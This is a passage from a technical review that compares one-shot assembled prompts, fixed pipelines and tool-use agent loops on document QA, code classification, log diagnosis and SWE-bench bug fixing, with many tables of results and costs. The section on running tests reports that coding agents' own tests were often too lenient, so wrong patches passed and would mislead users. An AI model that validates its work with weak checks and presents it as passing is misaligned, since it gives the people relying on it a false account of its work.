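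The 94% arm is an ideal pre-assembled prompt. In the formula for a single prompt's success, *a* is 1, so the score measures only *u*, how well the model uses the evidence. The arm relies on the answer key, so it isn't a realistic competitor to the loop, but it is a benchmark for assembly quality. The gap between a system's score and 94% is roughly what perfect selection would add, which for this loop is two points, or three questions.

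The same comparison also lists "traditional RAG", which uses a fixed prompt, at 24%. This is 68 points below the loop, but the two scores were measured under different conditions. The 24% comes from *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), which used an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with five passages of 300 tokens, a different correctness measure and only some of the questions. With the same model and measure, the paper's own loop averaged 32.7%, a gain of eight points. On five other document sets, that loop scored lower than the paper's fixed pipeline.

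Assembly mattered much more on DocFinQA. Reddy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered up to 67.5% of the development questions correctly when given the right passage, but at most 40.7% when given passages found by search. Better passage selection could therefore have raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

Even when a model is given the right passages, its score depends on the model and the prompt. In *PRISM*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the right FinanceBench passages, and it scored 94%, then 98% with a prompt that included hints about financial terms. That four-point gain from the prompt's wording alone is larger than the gap Suresh and colleagues found between the loop and the ideal prompt. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, scored only 57% with the right passages.

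The ideal prompt also shows how much of the cost goes to finding evidence. In tests by Ng and colleagues, the right passages came to about 1,100 input tokens per question, roughly a hundredth of the total used by Suresh and colleagues' loop on the same benchmark. With GPT-5-mini, putting whole filings into the prompt cost about ten times as much as supplying only the right passages. An assembly step would save most of that money if it could reliably find the right page without the answer key that the ideal prompt relies on.

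### A loop against a tuned pipeline

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, gave the fixed pipeline more help. It decided whether a question needed a search, rewrote the question as a short passage that might answer it, retrieved candidates and reranked them with a second model. In the loop, the model could use a single search tool as it chose, but had no reranker. They tested the steps on up to four datasets.

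F1 combines how many of the necessary searches a system made with how many of its searches were necessary, both as shares. nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Both measures run from 0 to 100 here.

| Step | Questions | Tuned pipeline | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search (F1) | Finance | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| | English grammar | 96.6 | 99.8 |
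| | FEVER claims | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query (nDCG@10) | Average of four datasets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the results (nDCG@10) | Average of two datasets | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Final answers judged correct (%), Qwen3-32B | Finance | 95.5 | 91.8 |

The loop was better at deciding when to search in the two narrow domains, and better at writing queries. It did badly on FEVER, where it often relied on memory and searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed a search. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary searches, but about 94% of the loop's searches were necessary.

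The pipeline was better at refining results. The loop could have searched again to improve poor results, but it did so in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. Its final results were slightly worse than those of one plain search.

On the finance questions, the pipeline also gave better final answers with three of the four model sizes, by about three to four points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better in the loop, scoring 58.4% against 51.4% in the pipeline. A language model graded these answers without a reference answer, so small differences may be unreliable.

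On average, the loop used 2.7 times as many input tokens on the finance questions and 3.6 times as many on the grammar questions. The often-quoted cost ratio of "up to 3.6" is therefore the input-token ratio for the grammar questions alone. The loop's output was 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, and its answers took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to arrive. These runs took at most three turns, so a loop that needed more turns would compare worse.

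### The strength of the fixed arm

Results on BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard search questions, show how much the choice of baseline matters. The questions come from online forums and often share little wording with the relevant pages. Suresh and colleagues compared their loop with a single search on 861 of these questions, using recall at rank one, the share of relevant documents that the top result accounts for. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loop scored 49.6% and the single search 8.4%. The loop used 52,300 tokens per question, compared with 20,400 for the single search.

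Both arms used a company search system built for speed and scale. The best search model listed scored 27.8% when used once. Compared with that score, the loop's advantage is 22 points instead of 41.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) tested different search models. For each one, it compared a single search with a ReAct loop that used the same search model, on BRIGHT and on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business documents. The scores are nDCG@10.

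| Benchmark | Search model | Language model in the loop | One search | Loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | Weaker | gpt-oss-120b | 19.6 | 33.9 | 14.3 |
| BRIGHT | Stronger | gpt-oss-120b | 38.3 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| BRIGHT | Stronger | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| ViDoRe v3 | Weaker | gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 62.4 | 6.6 |
| ViDoRe v3 | Stronger | gpt-oss-120b | 64.4 | 66.4 | 2.0 |
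| ViDoRe v3 | Stronger | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 4.9 |

With gpt-oss-120b, a better search model removed more than two-thirds of the loop's advantage on both benchmarks, but a better language model restored much of it. The loop averaged 764,000 input tokens and 107 seconds per question on ViDoRe v3, while one search took 0.67 seconds.

The loop's performance also varies. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) ran 116 questions about past conversations through several harnesses and found that scores depended strongly on the harness and the style of tool calling, even with the same data.

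The quality of a fixed selection also matters more when the prompt can hold less text. Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, retrieved 30 candidate messages from long conversations and passed either three or 20 of them to the model. Reranking the candidates before passing them on added 17.4 points when the model received three messages and 1.5 when it received 20. A comparison whose fixed arm has a tight limit and a poor ranking will therefore favor any system that can search again.

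### Predictable questions and evidence found in stages

A developer can tune a pipeline only for questions that resemble ones seen before. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran their loop unchanged on two benchmarks, BRIGHT and ViDoRe v3, and compared it with INF-X-Retriever, a system specialised for BRIGHT. INF-X-Retriever scored 63.4 on BRIGHT to the loop's 50.9, but only 51.0 on ViDoRe v3 to the loop's 69.2. When they gave INF-X-Retriever the loop's search model, its ViDoRe v3 score rose to 62.3, below the 64.4 that one plain search with that model scored.

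Ferrazzi and colleagues found a similar difference in query rewriting. The loop scored 7.8 points higher than the pipeline on Natural Questions, where users can ask about anything, but no higher on the finance questions. Deciding whether to search did not follow this pattern, as the loop did best at it in the narrow domains.

Some questions also require a sequence of searches that no one can plan in advance, as when Item 7 of the Calder Pumps filing leads to Note 14. The datasets in the Ferrazzi comparison rarely test this. They average 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents per question, and the loop seldom searched twice. But on DocFinQA, Uniyal and colleagues found that 91.8% of correct answers in the tool runs took more than three turns, and that the model changed its query or switched tools in 71.8% of runs.

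A question can need many documents without needing them in sequence. One part of BRIGHT, on the little-known programming language Pony, has about seven relevant documents per question. The loop of Suresh and colleagues scored only 7.1% there, against 5.4% for word matching. They attribute the low score to the loop reading a few documents in depth, while these questions call for a broad search. The measure exaggerates the failure, however, because a single top result can cover only about a seventh of the relevant documents.

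## Comparisons on software tasks

Software repositories suit this comparison because nearly everything the model might need is already on disk. A developer can put part or all of a repository into one prompt, or let the model search the files itself through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. As with documents, the results depend heavily on how well the researchers prepared the prompt.

### Classifying code, comments and commits

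Researchers who study software often have to sort thousands of items by hand. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) tested whether models could do the sorting, using four tasks from earlier studies in which people had labeled the items.

| Task | Question | Items | Data in the prepared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Does this changed line contribute to a bug fix, or is it something else? | 212 | The line and the changes around it |
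| Reviews | Does this code-review comment discuss a possible security defect? | 135 | The comment, its discussion thread and details of the proposed change |
| Commits | Does this commit (a saved set of changes) correct, adapt or improve the software? | 129 | The commit message |
| Repositories | Is this an engineered project, or something like homework? | 172 | The list of files and the README |

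The agents could obtain the same data and also explore the whole repository through a shell, with up to 50 steps and no internet access. The experiment ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 3 both as agents and with prepared prompts, but Llama 3.3 70B only with prepared prompts. One Sonnet agent used the provider's built-in tool calling, and another wrote its commands as plain text. Including two further Sonnet controls, the experiment produced 4,943 classifications. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting failed runs as wrong.

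| Task | Sonnet, prepared | Sonnet, agent (built-in / plain text) | Mistral, prepared | Mistral, agent | Llama, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 55.2 | 56.1 / 53.8 | 54.7 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| Reviews | 57.0 | 59.3 / 63.7 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| Commits | 91.5 | 89.9 / 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| Repositories | 83.1 | 87.8 / 84.3 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 65.1 |

Neither approach was better overall. On commits, each agent was probably within five points of its prepared counterpart. The same was true of both Sonnet agents on lines. This is a respectable result for the agents, since nobody had selected their context for them. But they also had access to more information. On commits, they did no better even though they could read the actual changes and the prepared prompt contained only the commit message.

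The agents' clearest gain was on repositories, where Mistral's accuracy rose by 7.6 points. But in one control, Sonnet scored 82.0% when given only the repository's name, almost as high as with the file list and README. Sonnet's training data evidently covered many of these projects, so this task is a weak test of how well a model finds evidence.

On reviews, the agents led partly because some prepared prompts were too long for the model's context window. Across all tasks, three to nine prompts overflowed in each prepared arm that received data, but no agent run did. Excluding the overflows raises prepared Sonnet's accuracy on reviews to 59.7%, about the same as the weaker Sonnet agent's. The context windows held 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, so models with million-token windows would overflow less often.

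### The crossover at 30,000 tokens

Agents cost more on average. Each Sonnet classification cost 2.6 cents with a prepared prompt and 6.7 or 8.5 cents with an agent, which is 2.5 or 3.2 times as much. For Mistral, the agent cost only 1.2 times as much. Sonnet took about 5 seconds with a prepared prompt and 25 to 29 seconds as an agent, while Mistral took 6 seconds with a prepared prompt and 21 as an agent. The cost averages exclude the prompts that overflowed, which were the longest, so prepared prompts look somewhat cheaper than they were.

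The cost of a prepared prompt rose almost in proportion to its length. An agent's cost hardly depended on how much data was available, because the agent read only parts of it. Above about 30,000 tokens of prepared data, the cheaper Sonnet agent cost less than the prepared prompt.

This threshold depends on the model's prices and on how much the agent reads. The Mistral agent's average cost equals the price of only about 10,000 input tokens, so its threshold should be much lower. If many questions could share a cached prompt, the threshold would be higher.

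### Items that people had labeled "unclear"

The human labelers marked 86 items "unclear", an answer the models could also give. On these items, one Sonnet agent never answered "unclear", and the other two agents did so once each. Härtel suggests that broad access to the repository made the agents overconfident. But prepared Sonnet, which had no such access, never answered "unclear" on these items either, so the model itself may be the cause. Llama answered "unclear" on 17 of the 86 items, but also on 42 items that people had found clear.

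Some of the human labels were doubtful. Härtel inspected 100 cases in which at least two approaches disagreed with the original label. The label was right and the models wrong in only 17. In 37 cases the label needed changing, in 40 the instructions allowed more than one answer, and six couldn't be resolved. Many of the doubtful "unclear" labels were on review comments, which the original study had labeled without the surrounding discussion. In another case, the human label followed a commit message that mentioned a fix, but the code showed only a cleanup, so an agent that read the code and answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

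The labels are too uncertain for accuracy differences of a few points to mean much. Two of the three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were also more than a year old when Härtel ran the tests in April 2026.

### Diagnosing failed builds

Many projects automatically build and test every change, and a failed build leaves a log. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compares 11 ways of preparing these logs for a model, including passing on the whole log, using 35 logs with a median length of about 5,000 lines. The maximum score is 1, with credit for naming the right kind of failure, citing the relevant evidence and files, and quoting the log accurately, and a penalty for confident errors.

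With a single call, scores ranged from 0.249 to 0.670, depending on the method. When the model could also use tools to search and read the original log for up to five turns, scores ranged from 0.688 to 0.749. Oin presents this as a sevenfold narrowing of the differences between methods.

However, the single-call scores are averages across three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini), while the loop used only Sonnet 4.6. It is fairer to compare the loop with Sonnet's single-call scores, shown here for six of the methods.

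| What the model received first | One call, average of three models | One call, Sonnet | Loop, Sonnet | Tool calls per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that match failure patterns, or the last 200 lines if there are too many matches | 0.666 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| Summary by Haiku | 0.632 | 0.704 | 0.690 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-5-mini | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
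| Whole log | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| Log compressed to about 800 tokens | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

With the best preparation, Sonnet scored 0.730 in one call and 0.735 in a tool-use loop. The best loop score, 0.749, was only 0.019 above the best single call, and Oin warns that adding more logs could shift the averages by 0.05. The loop helped most when the log was poorly prepared, raising the score by 0.43 when the log had been compressed too far and by 0.32 when the model received the whole log.

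Sending the whole log in one call scored badly, largely because the logs were so long. They averaged about 275,000 tokens, and Sonnet and Haiku tended to give no diagnosis when the input exceeded about 120,000. This method also cost 39 cents per log, compared with 3 cents for the pattern-matching method.

Tools had no consistent effect on confident errors, which became less common with six of the 11 methods and more common with four. The only change larger than one log in 35 (2.9 percentage points) was with the heavily compressed log, where confident errors fell from 13.3% of single-call diagnoses to 5.7% of loop runs (two of 35).

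These results come from a small benchmark of 35 logs. Oin used the same logs to choose the 120,000-token limit at which the winning method switches to the last 200 lines, which gave that method an advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference answers, and one person checked them.

### Bug fixing with a fixed pipeline

Studies of bug fixing have more contradictory results. Most use SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The system must write a patch (a set of code changes) that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human developers checked.

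Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether bug fixing needed an agent at all. They argued that agents misused their tools, sometimes took 30 or 40 turns, and let one wrong step affect everything after it. Their alternative was a static workflow using GPT-4o:

1. The model sees the repository's file names and picks suspicious files, with help from a search. It then narrows these down to functions and finally to the places to edit.
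2. It writes 40 candidate patches.
3. It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Code runs these along with the project's existing tests, filters the patches by the results and submits the most common one that remains.

Agentless, using GPT-4o, solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, and cost $0.70 per problem. The best of those agents solved 30.7% with the same model. Another, SWE-agent, solved 18.3% with GPT-4o and cost $2.53 per problem. Some commercial systems solved more, up to 43%, but their developers had not released the code.

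This evidence supports fixed steps rather than a single prompt. In the same comparison, a one-prompt baseline gave the model files found by word matching, and the model wrote a patch directly. The baseline solved 2.7% of the problems with GPT-4 and 4.3% with Claude 3 Opus.

The pipeline's weak point was finding the right code. Its first step included the necessary files for 82% of problems, but each final set of edit locations covered the reference fix for only about half. Commercial agents did better than Agentless on problems whose reports didn't indicate where to make the fix. Being able to keep searching should help most on those problems.

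### The whole repository in one prompt

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) dropped most of the search and put the repository into the prompt, after removing comments, tests and files in other languages. If the rest was still too long, the model ranked the files by relevance from the directory listing alone, and only the highest-ranked files were included. The files that needed changing were still in the prompt for 98.8% of problems. The prompt told the model to copy out the relevant code and reason step by step before writing a patch.

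They compared this with Agentless and with CodeAct, an open-source tool-use loop, on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Repository in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (six files chosen by Gemini) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

Claude's context window was too small for a whole repository, so Gemini 1.5 Pro read the repository and chose six files for Claude. The loop's scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Claude come from earlier reports.

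The single prompt did best with both Gemini models, while the loop led by more than nine points with Claude. The arms also had different budgets. The whole-repository and Agentless arms wrote eight patches and used tests and a vote to choose one, whereas the loop had one run of up to 60 rounds. Selection can't fully explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, however, because it still solved 51% of a 100-problem sample without test-based selection.

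The prompt's design strongly affected the results. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on 100 problems fell from 32% to 9%. Moving the relevant files from the front of the prompt to the end lowered the score from 32% to 26%. A researcher who used a plain prompt as the baseline could easily have concluded that the approach doesn't work.

The assembled prompt cost $2.60 per problem, compared with $0.87 for the loop and $0.25 for Agentless. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut the prompt's cost to about $0.73 when many problems concern the same code. That would be hard to achieve on SWE-bench, where problems from the same project use slightly different versions of its code.

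### Prompts with every needed file that still failed

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. For 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, they built 64,000-token prompts containing every file the reference fix changes, plus other code. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the problems, and GPT-5-nano solved none. In a simple loop with only a shell, GPT-5-nano solved 31%.

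The single prompt started with the files that the loop had to find itself, so missing evidence wasn't the prompt's problem. The loop's conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues conclude that loops succeed by breaking the problem into short steps, and that long single prompts exceed what current models can reliably reason about.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is too broad. Both models were small, and only GPT-5-nano worked in both arms. Raju and colleagues also mention a similar benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the problems. Jiang and colleagues reported 50.8% for the same model, using a carefully designed prompt, eight attempts and a different set of problems.

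### Patch format

GPT-5-nano may have failed partly because of clerical errors. Many of the patches in the single-prompt tests gave wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. A patch in the standard format must state which lines it changes, so a miscount can make it unusable even if the new code is right. In a loop, the model edits the files directly and version-control software produces the patch, so this mistake can't occur.

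Agentless and the whole-repository prompts also avoided it by having the model quote the old code and write its replacement, without line numbers. Raju and colleagues describe the malformed patches but don't count them, so the number that contained a correct fix is unknown.

Formatting alone can have a large effect. When Jiang and colleagues first ran Agentless with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the pipeline often couldn't parse the model's replies, and it solved 11% of the problems. After they adapted it to Gemini, it solved 32%. That 21-point gain is larger than most differences between single prompts and loops in these studies.

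### The choice of model

The results with Gemini and Claude suggest that the ranking also depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the loop's poor result with Gemini 1.5 Pro to tools and instructions designed around other models. Differences in training for tool use could have the same effect, though none of these experiments tested that.

*ContextBench* (2026) ran the same model, GPT-5, in five systems on 500 difficult tasks. Agentless solved 45.2%, and the four tool-use loops solved between 47.2% and 51.2%. The loops' lead of two to six points is modest, and Agentless may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to adapt its pipeline, which was built for Python, to the benchmark's eight programming languages.

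The benchmark also records which code each system read. Agentless found 61% of the files that human experts considered necessary, compared with 68% to 73% for the loops. Elaborate search tools didn't help much. The simplest loop, which had only shell commands, found nearly as many of the necessary files as the others and read far less irrelevant code. Agents often read the right code but left it out when listing the code their patch was based on. This resembles the gap between "seen" and "used" in the chemistry experiments.

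### The ability to run tests

An agent in a loop can run its code, see what breaks and try again, which a single prompt can't do. Agentless runs tests, but only to choose between finished patches. When it chose by voting alone, it solved 25.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, and adding the tests raised this to 32.0%.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much running code matters in a tool-use loop. Their agents attempted 200 SWE-bench problems under five levels of access, from unlimited test runs to none. At the lowest level, the projects' dependencies were missing, so the agents could read and edit code but not usefully run it. This lowered the share of problems solved by the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half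 as long.

One reason is that the agents' own tests were often too lenient. In 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failures, the patch passed the agent's tests but failed the official ones, so a user who saw only the agent's test results would have trusted a wrong patch.

The value of running code depends on whether the tests can detect the agent's mistakes. In *ExecCritic* (2026), GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback, 85.7% with tests written by a model, and 89.7% with feedback from the hidden official tests. A smaller Qwen model scored 61.2% without test feedback, 57.3% with its own tests, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6.

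Test runs therefore probably do not explain most of the 31-point gap for GPT-5-nano. The loop could also edit files directly, choose what to read and take several steps, and no experiment has separated the effects of these advantages for that model.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these differences and used more recent models. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash in two arms on 102 tasks that required making code run faster or use less memory. In one arm, the prompt included the files that the expert solution changed. In the other, an agent received only the task description and had up to 50 steps to explore the repository and run commands.

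The loop helped the agents produce substantially more working patches, even though nobody had told them which files to change. But their code was hardly any faster, whereas the experts' versions ran 15.5 times as fast on average.

### What coding agents do now

The leading coding products, including Claude Code and Codex, now use tool-use loops. Lin and colleagues examined 7,745 public traces from SWE-bench and found that every combination of agent and model ran code, with an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Newer benchmarks are designed for agents that use a loop. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers software for running language models, gives agents short instructions and has them explore the repository themselves. Its median reference solution changes 553 lines in seven files.

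A loop is the sensible default for this kind of work, because nobody knows in advance which files a change will touch and the agent can check whether its edits at least run. The evidence for single prompts in bug fixing comes mainly from models from 2024 and 2025. None of these studies compared a loop with a well-designed prompt that gave a 2026 model the whole repository, with several attempts and tests to select among them. The size of the loop's advantage over the best possible prompt is therefore unknown.

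SWE-bench Verified can no longer show whether a tool-use loop or a single assembled prompt works better on software tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A model that can reproduce a fix from its training data doesn't need to find the right files, which would hide the difference between a loop and a prompt.

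Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of all the problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, slightly less than GPT-5.6 scored with model-written tests. Differences of a few points between leading systems may therefore come from memorized fixes or lucky matches with faulty tests.

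OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. But according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company has since examined it for similar problems.

The products are not pure loops either. They load project instruction files before the work begins, and Oin notes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have some way of shortening long logs before the model reads them.

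## Designs that combine fixed steps with tool use

Some designs fall between one assembled prompt and an open loop. They fix some steps in advance, or start a loop from prepared material, such as the whole filings and shortened logs in the tests above.

### Nineteen tasks, one model

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested three main designs on 19 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 for all of them. The first was a static workflow, built by hand for each task. The second was a ReAct loop, in which the model had the workflow's tools but chose its own steps. The third was a single call with the loop's default prompt and no tools. Many of the tools were "pseudo-tools", functions that pass a small part of the problem to another model call.

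They also wrote and tuned single prompts by hand, some of which needed a second call to extract the answer. The table gives accuracy, with the cost in dollars per 100 tasks in brackets.

| Task | Static workflow | ReAct loop | One call, default prompt | One call, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 0.84 (0.28) | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Geometric shapes | 0.30 (0.63) | 0.35 (2.40) | 0.53 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.07) |
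| Penguins in a table | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.72 (0.54) | 0.93 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.05) |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.88 (0.29) | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.03) |
| FinQA | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.32 (0.95) | 0.62 (0.14) | 0.57 (0.10) |
| MedAgentBench | 0.87 (0.64) | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.00 (0.22) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| MedCalc, formulas | 0.81 (0.15) | 0.82 (1.20) | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.86 (0.20) |
| MedCalc, rules | 0.50 (0.27) | 0.47 (1.29) | 0.45 (0.21) | 0.62 (0.24) |
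| MuSR, murder mysteries | 0.68 (0.47) | 0.62 (1.34) | 0.52 (0.11) | 0.46 (0.16) |
| MuSR, object locations | 0.58 (0.34) | 0.36 (0.99) | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |
| MuSR, team allocation | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.49 (1.38) | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.21) |
| NaturalPlan, calendars | 0.62 (0.46) | 0.46 (0.79) | 0.54 (0.09) | 0.70 (0.26) |
| NaturalPlan, meetings | 0.37 (0.57) | 0.23 (0.91) | 0.23 (0.11) | 0.32 (0.27) |
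| NaturalPlan, trips | 0.21 (0.37) | 0.16 (1.19) | 0.17 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.35) |
| RuleArena, airline fees | 0.98 (0.97) | 0.89 (2.40) | 0.41 (1.12) | 0.46 (1.13) |
| RuleArena, income tax | 0.50 (1.01) | 0.15 (3.49) | 0.11 (0.68) | 0.55 (0.98) |
| RuleArena, basketball contracts | 0.61 (1.49) | 0.59 (2.95) | 0.67 (1.42) | 0.72 (1.62) |
| Arithmetic from tables | 0.90 (0.07) | 0.97 (0.69) | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.96 (0.03) |
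| τ-bench, retail service | 0.52 (4.75) | 0.56 (7.03) | 0.11 (3.50) | 0.11 (3.15) |
| **Average** | 0.64 (0.70) | 0.56 (1.66) | 0.47 (0.44) | 0.56 (0.48) |

The workflow was more accurate than the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks and cheaper on all of them. The largest accuracy gap was on FinQA, which asks numerical questions about company reports. The workflow scored 0.75, a single call 0.62 and the loop 0.32. Kumar and colleagues report that the loop's tool calls often failed because of syntax errors or unsuitable inputs.

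On MedAgentBench, the agent must look up patients in a record system, so a single call without tools scored zero. On the penguin questions, the prompt already contained the table, and a single call scored 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the loop and 0.63 for the workflow.

The tuned prompts averaged 0.56, the same as the loop, at less than a third of its cost. They had the highest score of the four designs on seven tasks, compared with eight for the workflow and four for the loop. Their average is lower because of MedAgentBench and τ-bench, two tasks for which Kumar and colleagues consider real tools essential. Without them, the workflow averages 0.63, the tuned prompts 0.62 and the loop 0.55. However, many of the tuned prompts included part of the workflow as a suggested procedure for the model to follow. Without such instructions, the tuned prompts averaged 0.50 over all 19 tasks.

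The workflows also got far more tuning than the loop. Over about six weeks, each author built and tuned one to three workflows, trying different tools and prompts on validation data. The loop kept a default prompt that software generated from the task description. A tuned loop might have done better, though Kumar and colleagues warn that tuning one is slow and expensive, and some of their badly planned loop experiments cost hundreds of dollars. Most test sets had about 100 items, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

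A model can do some of this engineering. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised the workflows for eight of the tasks, using automatically generated pseudo-tools, average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Most of the gain came from the meeting and trip tasks, which the generated programs solved perfectly with ordinary code and no model calls. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever revision did best on the evaluation data.

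The advantage of hand-built designs may shrink as models improve. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared general coding agents with systems hand-built for database questions. On one benchmark, the specialized system was more accurate and used fewer tokens with o3, a model from early 2025. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the general agent did better on both measures. DeepSeek-V3.1 is closer in age to o3, so the workflow's lead over the loop may not hold for current models.

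### A whole procedure in the prompt

A developer can also write the steps into the prompt and let the model follow them. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. In one arm, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a complete customer-service procedure as a flowchart. In the other, an orchestrator built with the LangGraph framework tracked the conversation and showed the model only the instructions for the current step. Wherever the flowchart branched, the orchestrator used an extra model call to choose the next step. Each arm handled 200 conversations per procedure, with Claude playing the customer.

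In this experiment, only the procedure was assembled in advance. The customer supplied the data over many turns, and neither arm had tools. The experiment therefore tests who should keep track of the steps, and has little bearing on whether to put a company filing into one prompt.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the procedure in the prompt and the second for the orchestrator.

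| Procedure | Steps | Task success (1 to 5) | Failed conversations | Model calls | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 4.53 / 4.17 | 11.5% / 24.0% | 8.7 / 10.8 | $0.103 / $0.077 |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 4.92 / 4.62 | 0.5% / 9.0% | 6.9 / 9.4 | $0.076 / $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 4.78 / 4.42 | 5.0% / 17.0% | 10.0 / 17.3 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

Claude Sonnet also judged the conversations, scoring each on five criteria. A conversation failed if it got 3 or less for task success. The prompt arm scored higher on all five criteria for all three procedures. Because a model may prefer its own unconstrained style, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations. It significantly favored the prompt arm in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the orchestrator in none, but the gap in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared. No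 people graded the conversations.

The result is fairly convincing for this type of orchestrator, but the arms differed in information as well as control. The orchestrated model was given one step at a time, while the other was given the whole procedure, so an orchestrator that also showed the full flowchart might have done better. Some of the failures may also have had other causes. Dennis and colleagues describe an agent that took a holiday budget of €2,600 as the total for four people. They blame the orchestrator for losing the information that the budget was per person, but the customer had not yet said this in the excerpt they print.

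Assuming no caching, the prompt arm cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the orchestrator because every call included the procedure. Caching the insurance procedure, which has about 4,000 tokens, over ten calls would lower the cost from 22 cents to about 13, less than the uncached orchestrator. The orchestrator would benefit less from caching because the instructions at the start of its prompt change from step to step.

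### Planning all tool calls first

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early alternative to ReAct, has the model plan every tool call before it sees any result. A planner lists the calls and labels each future result so that later calls can use it as input. Software then runs the calls, and a final model call writes the answer from the plan and the results.

For the Calder question, the plan could be to open Item 7, extract the name of any note it cites, and find that note in the filing. This would reach Note 14, but only because the plan already included a step for following citations.

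With GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average over six benchmarks, and its accuracy was 4.4 points higher. Much of the saving came from not resending long worked examples at every step. Current models rarely need such examples, and caching lowers the price of repeated text, so the saving would probably be smaller today.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found". ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO produced its remaining correct answers without any retrieved evidence, though Xu and colleagues present the result as robustness.

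Kumar and colleagues tested a similar design, in which the model wrote a complete program of tool calls for each question before running any of them. It averaged 0.49 to the loop's 0.56 and cost a little over half as much. It beat the loop on tracking object locations, 0.67 to 0.36, but scored 0.15 to the loop's 0.56 on τ-bench, probably because a customer's replies are hard to plan for.

### Tool calls inside code

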